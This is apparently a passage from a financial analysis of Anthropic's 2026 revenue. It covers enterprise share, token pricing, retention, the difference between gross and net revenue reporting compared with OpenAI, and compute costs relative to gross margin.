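The first warning is almost certainly right. If revenue had kept growing 144% a quarter for four quarters after the second quarter of 2026, it would have reached about $410 billion a quarter. Even at 47% a quarter, it would reach about $79 billion by the third quarter of 2027, or $314 billion a year. Anthropic was planning for much less. Its forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, which Reuters reported in August, requires growth of a little over 4% a month from October's level, about the same as in the slow months of August and September.

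## Who pays Anthropic, and for what

In the summer of 2026, analysts often claimed that enterprises supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook gave this share in a note of 9 June and repeated it in the Morningstar interview. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* also gave it in June. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* put business customers' share at about 85%.

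Rolfes did not give a source for the 80% figure or define "enterprise", which can mean only large corporations or any business, including a two-person startup. Rolfes also said in the interview that Claude Code and enterprise customers together generated "more than half" of revenue. That would be an odd description if enterprises alone supplied 80%, so the 80% figure was probably a loose estimate.

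If "enterprise" means any business, the 80% figure is plausible and may be too low. Sacra reports from the filing that customers who paid at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 2026 supplied 74% of revenue in that period. Hardly any private individuals spend that much on Claude, so the business share must be at least about 74%. The other 26% came from about 40 million smaller customers, some of which are also businesses.

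The 80% figure is probably too high if it refers only to large corporations. According to figures in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026), more than 11,900 customers paid at least $100,000, but only about 250 of them belong to the Fortune 500, the 500 largest American companies by revenue. The rest include foreign corporations, but presumably also many mid-sized firms and startups.

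### Why 80% enterprise and 79% consumption are different measures

From January to September 2026, Anthropic earned $26.3 billion from consumption (79% of revenue) and $6.9 billion from subscriptions (21%). *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) put usage-based sales at exactly 80% for the first half of the year. The consumption share is easy to confuse with the enterprise share, but it is based on how customers pay rather than who they are.

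| | Pays for usage | Pays a fixed fee |
|---|---|---|
| Business | A software company that builds Claude into its product | A design firm that buys 50 seats |
| Individual | A hobbyist who uses the API | A student on a monthly plan |

The 79% covers the left column of the table and the 80% covers the top row. If both figures are right, usage fees from businesses make up between 59% and 79% of revenue. At 59%, usage fees from individuals would make up a fifth of revenue, which is hard to believe, so the true figure is probably close to 79%.

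The mix changed little during the year. Subtracting the first half from the nine-month total gives a consumption share of about 78% for the third quarter, when token prices fell. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic has no advertising income.

### Token prices and plans

Sacra lists these token prices for the models on sale in the autumn of 2026:

| Model | Per million input tokens | Per million output tokens |
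|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 |

Customers pay less for work that can wait, which Anthropic runs in batches, and for input that the model has already processed. With the second discount, called prompt caching, repeated input to Fable 5.1 costs $0.25 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal price, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

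The cost of processing a text depends on both the list price per token and the tokenizer, the software that splits the text into tokens. According to Anthropic's price page, as quoted by Allmind, the tokenizer for Claude 4.7 and later models produces about 30% more tokens from the same text. A customer who moved to one of these models at an unchanged list price would therefore pay about 30% more for the same text. Anthropic would have to cut the list price by about 23% to offset this.

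Subscribers pay by the month, at prices that Sacra also lists:

| Plan | Monthly price | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | An allowance for one person |
| Max | $100 or $200 | A larger allowance for one person |
| Team, standard seat | $25, or $20 with annual billing | An allowance for one employee |
| Team, premium seat | $125, or $100 with annual billing | A higher-priced seat for one employee |
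| Enterprise, self-service | from $20 per seat with annual billing, at least 20 seats | Access, with all usage charged at API prices |

The allowances stop customers from running the models all day for a fixed fee. Some buyers have sued over them. According to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had advertised Max as offering "5x or 20x more usage", and a US judge let key claims about this advertising proceed but dismissed others.

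Large companies no longer pay a fixed fee. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison (2026) observed in May that enterprise customers were now paying API prices, while Willison subscribed to the $100 Max plan. Willison thought API pricing helped explain why companies were surprised by their bills.

### What a long coding task costs

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5.1 to rebuild part of a large program, and the work takes 400 steps. At each step, the model receives an average of 100,000 tokens of code, test results and notes on its earlier work, and writes 1,000 tokens. That makes 40 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens. Most of the input repeats earlier steps, so suppose only one million input tokens are new.

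| | Tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated input | 39 million | $390.00 | $9.75 |
| New input | 1 million | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Output | 0.4 million | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Total | 40.4 million | $420.00 | $39.75 |

Caching cuts the bill by more than 90%, not counting any fee for storing the material. Without caching, the same 400 steps would cost $168 on Opus 5.5 and $84 on Sonnet 5.5.

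With caching, an employee who ran one such task on each of 20 working days a month would use $795 worth of tokens. An employer on an Enterprise plan would pay that on top of the $20 seat fee. Most employees use Claude far less, but a few heavy users are enough to make usage fees much larger than seat fees.

Sacra mentions a much bigger job, a biology project in which about 950 of Anthropic's own agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours. At Fable 5.1's list prices, a customer would pay $2,100 for that many input tokens or $10,500 for that many output tokens.

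### Claude Code's $2.5 billion

Anthropic announced on 12 February 2026 that Claude Code's run rate was above $2.5 billion (Axios, *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation*, 2026). It had more than doubled since the start of the year, and the number of weekly users had also doubled. Claude Code made up about 18% of Anthropic's $14 billion total run rate at the time.

The $2.5 billion figure for Claude Code stayed in use long after it was out of date. PitchBook's June note still used it, next to a company total of $47 billion from late May. Dividing one by the other gives Claude Code about 5% of revenue, or less than 4% with July's $65 billion, but both percentages are misleading because they combine figures from different dates. Rolfes avoided this mistake in the later interview by saying that Claude Code had passed $2.5 billion "back in February".

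Anthropic seems not to have published a newer run rate for Claude Code. If Claude Code had kept its 18% share, its run rate in July would have been about $11.6 billion. If it was the main source of growth, its share has risen and its run rate is higher. This is only a guess based on a share that was five months old.

Even Anthropic would have to make some arbitrary choices to calculate Claude Code's current revenue. Some customers pay for it through a Pro or Max plan, and others pay API prices for each token. A subscriber who pays $100 a month might use both Claude Code and the chat assistant, and the invoice doesn't divide the $100 between them.

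The filing's consumption and subscription figures each include some Claude Code revenue, and nobody can calculate the total from either. Claude Code revenue also differs from Anthropic's total revenue from programming, which includes what customers pay when other companies' coding tools send requests to Claude through the API.

### Large and small customers

Ehsan reports that the number of customers who paid at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from more than 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 a year later. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or about $2.2 million each. The 40 million smaller customers paid an average of about $230, slightly less than the price of a year of the Pro plan.

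Ehsan takes the wider customer base as a sign that revenue can hold up, but many of the 11,900 were probably existing customers who spent more. A firm that paid $15,000 in the first year and $135,000 in the second would have joined the group without being a new customer. Anthropic already had more than 300,000 business customers in September 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), so many firms could have joined this way.

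Anthropic also has some very large customers. Futurum Group counted 500 with annualized spending above $1 million in February 2026 and more than 1,000 in early April. Franzen reports from the filing that more than 1,900 had reached $1 million by the end of September, including about 250 with at least $10 million. The filing's standard is stricter because it counts what customers paid over twelve months. A company that began spending $200,000 a month in July would immediately have annualized spending above $1 million, but by the end of September it would have paid only $600,000.

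PitchBook said the spring group had an "annual contract value" above $1 million, which suggests signed contracts for that amount. Rolfes later said the same group was spending that much "on an annualized basis", which is a much weaker claim.

The five largest customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8.3 billion, and none of them supplied more than 10%. Sacra adds that their combined share was 21% in the third quarter, which implies that it was almost 30% in the first half.

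Before the filing, PitchBook worried that Amazon and Google might account for 15% to 30% of revenue. The 10% ceiling makes this less likely but still possible, because each could be just below it. The customers counted in the filing must be the companies that use Claude, even when they buy it through a cloud platform. Nearly half of first-half revenue came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so if those three counted as the customers, at least one would almost certainly have exceeded 10%.

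### What 900% retention means

Net revenue retention compares the same customers' spending a year apart, counting those who have left as zero and leaving out new ones. A company whose customers all renew without changing their spending has retention of 100%.

In June, PitchBook had estimated Anthropic's retention at 140%, with an upper bound of 170%. Both figures would be excellent for an ordinary software company, but they were far below the 900% in the filing. At 140%, nearly all of Anthropic's growth would have had to come from new customers.

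The 900% figure doesn't show how many customers stayed or how widely the growth was spread. Suppose ten customers each paid $100,000 last year. Three leave, six continue to pay the same, and one increases its spending to $8.4 million. The group now pays $9 million instead of $1 million, so retention is 900%. The number of customers above $100,000 suggests that Anthropic's growth was much more widely spread than in this example.

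The retention figure is also a poor guide to the next year. Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September 2026 was about $35 billion. Another year of 900% retention would raise that to more than $300 billion from existing customers alone, well above the company's own forecast for 2028.

### Customers who break the rules

About 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policies or commercial terms. This doesn't include revenue from rule-breakers Anthropic failed to identify.

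Fried reports that some outside experts told Axios or said publicly that much of this revenue probably comes from distillation, which means sending a model an enormous number of requests and using the answers to train another model. If the experts are right, some of these customers were paying Anthropic for answers they used to train competitors to Claude, and losing them might be good for Anthropic in the long run.

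Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) covers everyone who sends input to Claude, including people who reach it through a cloud provider or another company's product. Anthropic may warn users it suspects of breaking the policy, limit their use, or cut them off. A warning may not reduce revenue if the customer then follows the rules. EconoTimes notes that the 5% to 7% is not a forecast of lost business, and that Anthropic gave no date or amount for the effect of stricter enforcement.

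Losing all of these customers would reduce Anthropic's run rate by less than it rose in October, when it grew 14%. Ordinary customers leaving is a bigger risk to revenue.

### How easily customers can leave

Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises customers to keep their freedom to leave by resisting long-term contracts, and notes that some organizations have already cut back because of the cost. Michael Levine, the finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, gave another reason to avoid long contracts in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026): "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space", because a competitor could leap ahead at any time.

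Anthropic signed more contracts over the summer, but its contracted revenue grew more slowly than its sales. Sacra reports that contracted revenue Anthropic had not yet recognized rose from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September. That is a 28% increase, while quarterly revenue rose 47%.

Switching is easiest for companies that already have accounts with several suppliers. Sacra writes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. A company can also switch for commercial reasons. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered the same market with Claude for Legal.

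PitchBook argued in June that leaving Anthropic is harder than it looks. It estimated that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of model quality, loses half its value in six to twelve months. But companies have built Claude Code into the automated systems that test and release their software, and into their compliance procedures. Replacing it means changing and rechecking those systems, which takes longer than redirecting API requests to another model.

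This argument is stronger for Claude Code than for the rest of Anthropic's business, and PitchBook offered no data on how long switching takes. Its retention estimate was far off, although in the direction that favors its case. Programmers can also try a rival tool on a single project, so a company can shift its spending gradually without deciding to leave.

The third quarter provides better evidence of customer loyalty. Customers were free to switch to strong, cheaper rival models, but Anthropic's revenue still grew by $5.4 billion. However, spending on AI was growing quickly everywhere, which may have hidden some losses to competitors. Nobody has yet seen how loyal Anthropic's customers are when their AI budgets stop growing.

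The cost may not force many large companies to cut back soon. Fried reports that Anthropic's large customers in the Fortune 500 spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. Smaller software companies that resell Claude inside their own products are more exposed to the cost, since token prices directly affect their profits.

Losing a single customer would do Anthropic limited damage. If an average customer among its five largest had moved half of its usage to a competitor in the third quarter, Anthropic would have lost about $360 million, or 2% of its revenue that quarter. A better rival model is more dangerous because it would give thousands of customers the same reason to switch at once.

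## How the figure compares with OpenAI's revenue

When the $65 billion figure came out in August 2026, the latest run rate for OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, was a little over $40 billion. Axios reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, had given that number in an internal message the week before. Anthropic therefore seemed to be selling about 60% more than OpenAI, though Axios warned that the two companies might not measure revenue the same way.

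On 15 August, two days before the $65 billion report, Lipschultz and Metz compared OpenAI's $40 billion with Anthropic's $47 billion from May, the latest Anthropic run rate then public. The reported gap then grew from $7 billion to $25 billion, mainly because the May figure was out of date.

The two companies seem to annualize their sales in much the same way. However, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI declined to explain its calculation, so small differences are possible. A larger and better documented difference concerns sales through cloud companies.

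### Gross and net reporting

Suppose a business buys $100 of model use through its account with a cloud company. The cloud company collects the $100, keeps $20 and passes $80 on to the AI company. The 20% share is an assumption to keep the numbers simple.

Under gross reporting, the AI company counts the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's $20 as an expense. Under net reporting, it counts only the $80. If running the model costs $40 and there are no other costs, the two methods give these results:

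| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cost of running the model | $40 | $40 |
| Expense for the cloud company's share | $20 | none |
| Profit | $40 | $40 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 40% | 50% |

The AI company ends up with the same $40 either way, but gross reporting makes its revenue 25% higher and its profit margin lower.

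Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product, is instead higher under gross reporting. Futurum Group notes that Anthropic lists its partners' share under sales and marketing, so it does not count as a direct cost. In the example, gross margin would be 60% under gross reporting and 50% under net reporting.

Under US accounting rules, the method a company must use depends on whether it is the principal in a sale, meaning the party that provides the product to the customer, or an agent who arranges the sale for someone else. A bookshop that buys a book for $12 and sells it for $20 is a principal and reports $20 in revenue, while a travel agent who arranges a $500 flight for a $25 commission reports $25.

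When an AI company sells through a cloud company, either of them could be the principal. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20. If the AI company is the principal, the cloud company is only a sales agent, and the AI company reports $100 in revenue. If the cloud company is the principal, the AI company is its supplier and reports the $80 it receives.

Francine McKenna, an accounting professor who writes the newsletter The Dig, explained in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) what determines whether a company reports gross or net revenue. It depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. McKenna said that two companies with the same business model could reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they made to the SEC. Anthropic considers itself the principal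 and reports gross revenue, while OpenAI reports only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft.

### How much of Anthropic's revenue passes through partners

Reuters obtained Anthropic's confidential draft S-1 in September. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese article by 龙 that relays the Reuters report, says Anthropic argues that it sets the price and delivers the service. According to the draft, Anthropic also contracts directly with customers whose payments Amazon and Google collect. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and the two cloud companies were responsible for collecting 60% of it.

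Direct contracts and control over prices are good reasons to treat Anthropic as the principal, and an agent might collect bills on a principal's behalf. But Anthropic credits the cloud companies' sales networks with helping it reach their existing customers, so it doesn't control those relationships alone. Anthropic kept reporting revenue gross throughout the SEC's review of its filing. The SEC doesn't certify accounts, but its staff can demand changes, so gross reporting is probably within the rules.

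Partners have become much more important to Anthropic's sales since 2023. In the table, the shares for 2023 to 2025 come from 龙, and the share for the first half of 2026 comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Total revenue is as reported by Rijo. The amounts for 2023, 2024 and 2026 are calculated from these shares and totals.

| Period | Total revenue | Share through cloud platforms | Amount |
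|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | about $5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | about $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 47% | $2.16 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.286 billion | 48% | about $7.8 billion |

These amounts include the partners' share as well as Anthropic's. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million in distribution fees in 2025, or 16 cents of every dollar that came through them. That was just under 8% of Anthropic's total revenue. Net of those fees, its 2025 revenue would have been about $4.23 billion instead of $4.585 billion.

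A person familiar with Anthropic's finances separately told Axios that switching to net reporting would lower its revenue by about 6% to 10%. The two estimates agree, so 8% is a reasonable figure for July. An 8% reduction would lower the $65 billion run rate by about $5 billion, to roughly $60 billion. Anthropic may have negotiated different fees since 2025, but even a 20% partner share would leave a run rate of almost $59 billion.

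According to 龙, Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had told investors and employees that Anthropic's accounting method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it was following established accounting rules as the principal. OpenAI was right about the size of the effect, because the partners' share of the $47 billion run rate in May was probably close to $4 billion. But the effect accounts for only a fifth of the $25 billion gap in August.

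### OpenAI's $70 billion and the October correction

In late September, Axios and other news organizations reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $70 billion. It had apparently grown by about 75% since August and caught up with Anthropic's run rate, which was about $71 billion at the end of September.

On 8 October, Mills (2026) corrected OpenAI's annualized revenue from $70 billion to $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The higher figure had come from information for investors in which OpenAI "grossed up" its revenue to match Anthropic's method. Sources told Mills that investors had wanted a direct comparison. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, the Financial Times also reported the lower figure, citing documents that OpenAI had shared with its financial backers.

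So OpenAI had used the same method it had criticized a few months earlier. A grossed-up figure is useful to an investor who knows it is grossed up, but the first press reports presented this one as OpenAI's revenue.

The correction was easy to mistake for a fall in sales. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) is accurate about the numbers, but its headline could make readers think that business had gone badly in September. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) said in November that people took the discrepancy as an admission that AI companies' business models were weaker than their leaders claimed. If Mills's sources are right, both figures described the same sales, so the discrepancy was not such an admission. It is a better reason to distrust run rates that appear in the press without a definition.

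The size of OpenAI's adjustment is surprising. Gross reporting adds about 8% to 9% to Anthropic's net revenue, but it added 40% to OpenAI's. The extra $20 billion should be the part of customers' payments that OpenAI's partners keep. How much partners must have sold depends on the share they keep:

| Average share kept by partners | Customer spending through partners | As a share of $70 billion |
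|---|---|---|
| 20% | $100 billion | impossible |
| 40% | $50 billion | 71% |
| 60% | $33 billion | 48% |
| 80% | $25 billion | 36% |

Even if OpenAI made every sale through a partner, the partners would have to keep 29% on average to account for $20 billion. OpenAI sells many ChatGPT subscriptions itself, so either partners keep considerably more than 29% of the sales they make, or the $70 billion included something besides partner sales.

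One likely explanation is that Microsoft sells OpenAI's models as part of its cloud service and pays OpenAI something closer to a royalty. In that case Microsoft would be the principal, and OpenAI would be right to report net. The $70 billion would then measure customers' spending on OpenAI's models, but a large part of it would be Microsoft's revenue.

OpenAI's run rate has hardly changed since the correction. Forlini cites a Wall Street Journal report that it was about $50 billion at the end of November, around 20% below OpenAI's internal target, which implies a target of about $62 billion. The Journal's anonymous sources partly blamed the poor reception of the GPT-6.2 model, and Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, adds that customers had not increased their spending. Forlini also mentions that a new Google model was gaining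 market share.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "rapidly growing" and that its run rate from enterprise customers had doubled in the third quarter. But that quarter ended in September, so the doubling doesn't conflict with two flat months afterwards.

### Third-quarter revenue

Reported revenue is a firmer basis for comparison than run rates. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first gave OpenAI's revenue for July to September. OpenAI shared its results with investors on 10 November, and the Wall Street Journal saw documents about them. Anthropic's figure of almost $17 billion is better sourced because it comes from its public filing.

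*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, which implies about $5.7 billion in the first quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's revenue divided by OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | about $5.7 billion | 0.8 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | 1.7 |
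| Third | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | 1.7 |

Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI's had been more than twice as large. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled over the following year, so it must have been around $3.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $1.4 billion.

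OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50% in the third quarter and Anthropic's by 47%, so in percentage terms the same article was right that OpenAI was regaining momentum while Anthropic slowed. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion and OpenAI's by $3.3 billion, so the gap between them widened from $4.9 billion to $7 billion. OpenAI's momentum also didn't last, as its run rate was about the same in November as in September, while Anthropic's rose 14% in October alone.

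The different accounting methods affect quarterly figures too. Taking 8% off Anthropic's third-quarter revenue leaves about $15.6 billion, which is still 56% more than OpenAI's $10 billion.

OpenAI's quarterly revenue also provides a rough check on its run rates. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four gives an annual pace of $40 billion as of mid-August, which agrees well with Brockman's figure. At the quarter's average growth of about 14% a month, the run rate at the end of September should have been about $46 billion, somewhat less than the $50 billion that OpenAI told investors. September may have been a strong month, or OpenAI may have based its figure on a shorter recent period. Forlini notes that some companies annualize a single day's revenue. Either way, the quarterly revenue fits a run rate of $50 billion much better than one of $70 billion.

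### Operating losses

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, Dina reports. Because revenue grew faster, the loss fell from 150% of revenue to 109%. The adjusted loss excludes stock-based pay, which cost another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings the operating loss to $13.5 billion, the same figure Landymore gave in December.

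Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million includes pay in shares, so it should be compared with OpenAI's $13.5 billion loss. Excluding that pay, Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of 15% of revenue, or about $2.5 billion, while OpenAI had a loss of $10.9 billion. The companies may define their adjusted figures differently, but that could hardly explain a gap of $13 billion in one quarter.

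The percentages also depend on the accounting method. If gross reporting raised OpenAI's quarterly revenue by the same 40% as its run rate, the $10.9 billion adjusted loss would be 78% of revenue instead of 109%.

OpenAI can sustain such losses for some time. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, according to a report by The Information that Forlini cites, and a source told Fortune that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is available cash, it would last almost three years at this year's rate.

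### Consumers and companies

OpenAI built its business on ChatGPT, which it sells mainly to individuals, while Anthropic concentrated on selling to companies. The difference is now smaller. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was on track to earn over half of its revenue from enterprise customers by the end of the year. Brockman said in early November that it had already passed half.

If enterprise customers supplied half of OpenAI's $50 billion run rate at the end of September, they were spending about $25 billion a year. Customers who pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year supplied about 74% of its revenue, which is about $53 billion a year at its September run rate, or about twice the OpenAI figure. Anthropic's lead among companies is therefore probably larger than its lead in total revenue.

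This comparison depends on whether revenue is reported gross or net, because people who buy AI models through a cloud company are nearly always buying for a business. Adding the whole $20 billion adjustment to OpenAI's enterprise sales would raise them to about $45 billion. Companies may therefore be spending almost as much on OpenAI's models as on Anthropic's, with OpenAI receiving a much smaller share of the money.

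Survey figures from June suggest that the two companies also had similar numbers of business customers, with 34.4% of US firms paying for Anthropic's products and 32.3% paying for OpenAI's. A firm can pay for both, and such a survey counts a firm with one $20 subscription the same as one that spends $10 million. Anthropic earned 1.7 times as much as OpenAI that quarter, even though OpenAI's total included revenue from millions of consumers. Anthropic's advantage must therefore come mostly from how much its business customers spend, and hardly at all from their number.

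OpenAI is probably still ahead among individuals. Its revenue from outside the enterprise business was running at up to $25 billion a year in September. Anthropic's smaller customers were paying about $18 billion, and some of those customers are businesses. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February. Landymore reported in November that OpenAI had put its advertising run rate at $1 billion in August. That was about 2.5% of OpenAI's total at the time, so advertising doesn't yet affect the comparison much.

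ChatGPT subscriptions are also a steadier source of revenue than Anthropic's usage fees. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. As OpenAI sells more to companies, its revenue will probably become less steady, like Anthropic's.

### Who led, and by how much

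The two companies' figures can be compared on a net basis by taking 8% off Anthropic's, or on a gross basis by adding 40% to OpenAI's. The gross comparison assumes that the adjustment from September also holds for other dates. Each cell below gives Anthropic's figure first and OpenAI's second, in billions of dollars.

| Measure | As reported | Both net | Both gross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run rates known in August | 65 and 40 | 60 and 40 | 65 and 56 |
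| Third-quarter revenue | 17.0 and 10.0 | 15.6 and 10.0 | 17.0 and 14.0 |
| Run rates at the end of September | 71 and 50 | 65 and 50 | 71 and 70 |
| Latest run rates | 81 and 50 | 75 and 50 | 81 and 70 |

The latest run rate is from the end of October for Anthropic and the end of November for OpenAI.

On a net basis, Anthropic led by about $20 billion in August, or 50%. In September, Axios estimated a lead of $19 billion to $21 billion after the accounting change. On a gross basis, the lead was probably closer to $9 billion, and at the end of September the two companies were nearly level.

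Net figures better reflect the companies' finances, because neither company can spend the share that its partners keep. They are also more reliable, since two separate estimates support the 8% adjustment for Anthropic, while the 40% adjustment for OpenAI relies on a single figure, and it is unclear exactly what that figure includes. Gross figures are more useful for judging demand. On a gross basis, OpenAI was much closer to Anthropic in the summer of 2026 than a comparison of $65 billion with $40 billion suggests.

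## What it costs to earn a dollar of revenue

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about 58 cents on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, a figure known as its compute ratio. Analysts have focused more on gross margin, which subtracts only the direct cost of delivering the product. PitchBook's Rolfes told Morningstar after the $65 billion report that "my big focus is on gross margin". *Anthropic's S-1*, a preview of the filing by the investor site Augment, called gross margin the number that most separates optimists from pessimists about AI developers.

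Published estimates of Anthropic's margin in 2026 run from 29% to 89%. Most of that spread comes from disagreement about what to count.

### Why gross margin is hard to define for an AI developer

Working out Anthropic's gross margin requires separating the cost of serving customers from the cost of developing new models. This is hard because its largest expense is chips, and the same chips can answer customers' requests in the afternoon and train the next model at night.

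Suppose an AI company has $100 in revenue and spends $50 on chips, $20 of it to serve customers and $30 to train new models. Its gross margin is 80% if only serving counts as a direct cost, and 50% if training counts too.

Leaving out training makes sense when calculating what an extra sale earns. But training is also a regular cost of staying in business, because a company that stopped would soon be selling an outdated model. MBI Deep Dives' *The Long-term Reality of Hyperscalers* makes this objection to an example by Dario Amodei that ignores training and assumes a 67% margin on serving customers.

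Even what counts as a cost of serving is unclear. A company could treat free users' conversations as a direct cost or as marketing. It also has to decide how to classify the cost of idle chips and of its own engineers' use of the models. Cape Fear Advisors noted before the filing that companies use judgment in grouping costs on an income statement. For example, OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, about half of which it paid to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. If OpenAI had counted all of those payments as direct costs, its gross margin would have been negative.

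### PitchBook's estimate

PitchBook used the simplest method in its note of 9 June, subtracting all computing costs from revenue. Anthropic had spent $0.71 on computing per dollar of revenue in the first quarter and projected $0.56 for the second. PitchBook concluded that Anthropic's gross margin was about 29% in the first quarter and would rise to 44% in the second.

PitchBook considered the third quarter the real test because SpaceX, one of Anthropic's computing suppliers, had charged a reduced price while its capacity came online and began charging full price in July. PitchBook wrote that if the ratio kept improving at full price, the gains were structural, but if it got worse, the second quarter had been "a timing artifact".

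### What the filing showed

These figures can be checked against the S-1 and its first amendment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the expense for the first half of 2026. The filing also reports compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by this expense, the inverse of the compute ratio. Tully reports a compute efficiency of 2.08 for the second quarter, which implies an expense of about $5.6 billion and leaves $3.4 billion for the first quarter. Sacra gives an expense of $9.863 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025. For the fourth quarter of 2025, Tully gives revenue per dollar of expense as both 67 cents and 69 cents, either of which implies an expense of about $3 billion.

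| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Compute ratio | Margin by PitchBook's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nine months of 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | 1.72 | −72% |
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | about $3.0 billion | about 1.5 | about −47% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 0.72 | 28% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 0.48 | 52% |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 0.58 | 42% |

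PitchBook's first-quarter figure was off by only a cent. The second quarter was much better than Anthropic had projected, because revenue was higher and computing cost about $500 million less. The improvement since early 2025 is even larger. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic then took in about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, a compute ratio of 2.5.

The last column of the table is not a gross margin because, as Lorica points out, the expense includes the training of new models. Sacra also warns that the ratio "does not establish a gross margin". It is unclear whether the filing reports a gross margin. Sacra's profile, which draws heavily on the filing, gives none. In the week of the filing, The Information ran Palazzolo's newsletter *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, but that 85% cannot be the margin after all computing costs,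 because computing took 48% of revenue even in Anthropic's best quarter.

### Where margins of 70% to 85% come from

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, has published much higher margins than PitchBook has. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) wrote in *AI Value Capture* on 1 May that Anthropic's gross margin "on their inference infrastructure" had risen from 38% to over 70% since the start of the year. This margin counts only the cost of serving customers, not the cost of training. The newsletter Fireside Alpha (2026), summarizing a later SemiAnalysis discussion, reports an estimated margin of 85% or more on API sales.

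Nishball and colleagues credit most of the improvement to cheaper tokens. In their comparison, the best setup of Nvidia's newer GB300 system produced about 17 times as many tokens per second as the best setup of the older H100, but cost about 70% more to own and run. That would cut the cost of a token by about 90%. The comparison comes from tests on open models, and Anthropic also uses other chips, so its savings may be quite different.

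Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 in November 2025 at a third of the price of earlier Opus models. But according to Nishball and colleagues, the average price per token rose because many customers then switched to Opus from the cheaper Sonnet.

Dylan Patel, who co-wrote the article, has also compared cost and revenue per megawatt of electricity, the usual measure of a data center's size. *Revenue per megawatt*, by the investor Tunguz, quotes Patel's estimate that a megawatt of computing capacity costs $10 million to $15 million, while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. Patel said that Anthropic could spend $10 on serving customers, earn $50, and put all the profit into training.

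On those numbers, Anthropic's margin on serving customers would be 80%. But if it spent the other $40 on training, its computing costs would equal its revenue, and PitchBook's method would give a margin of zero.

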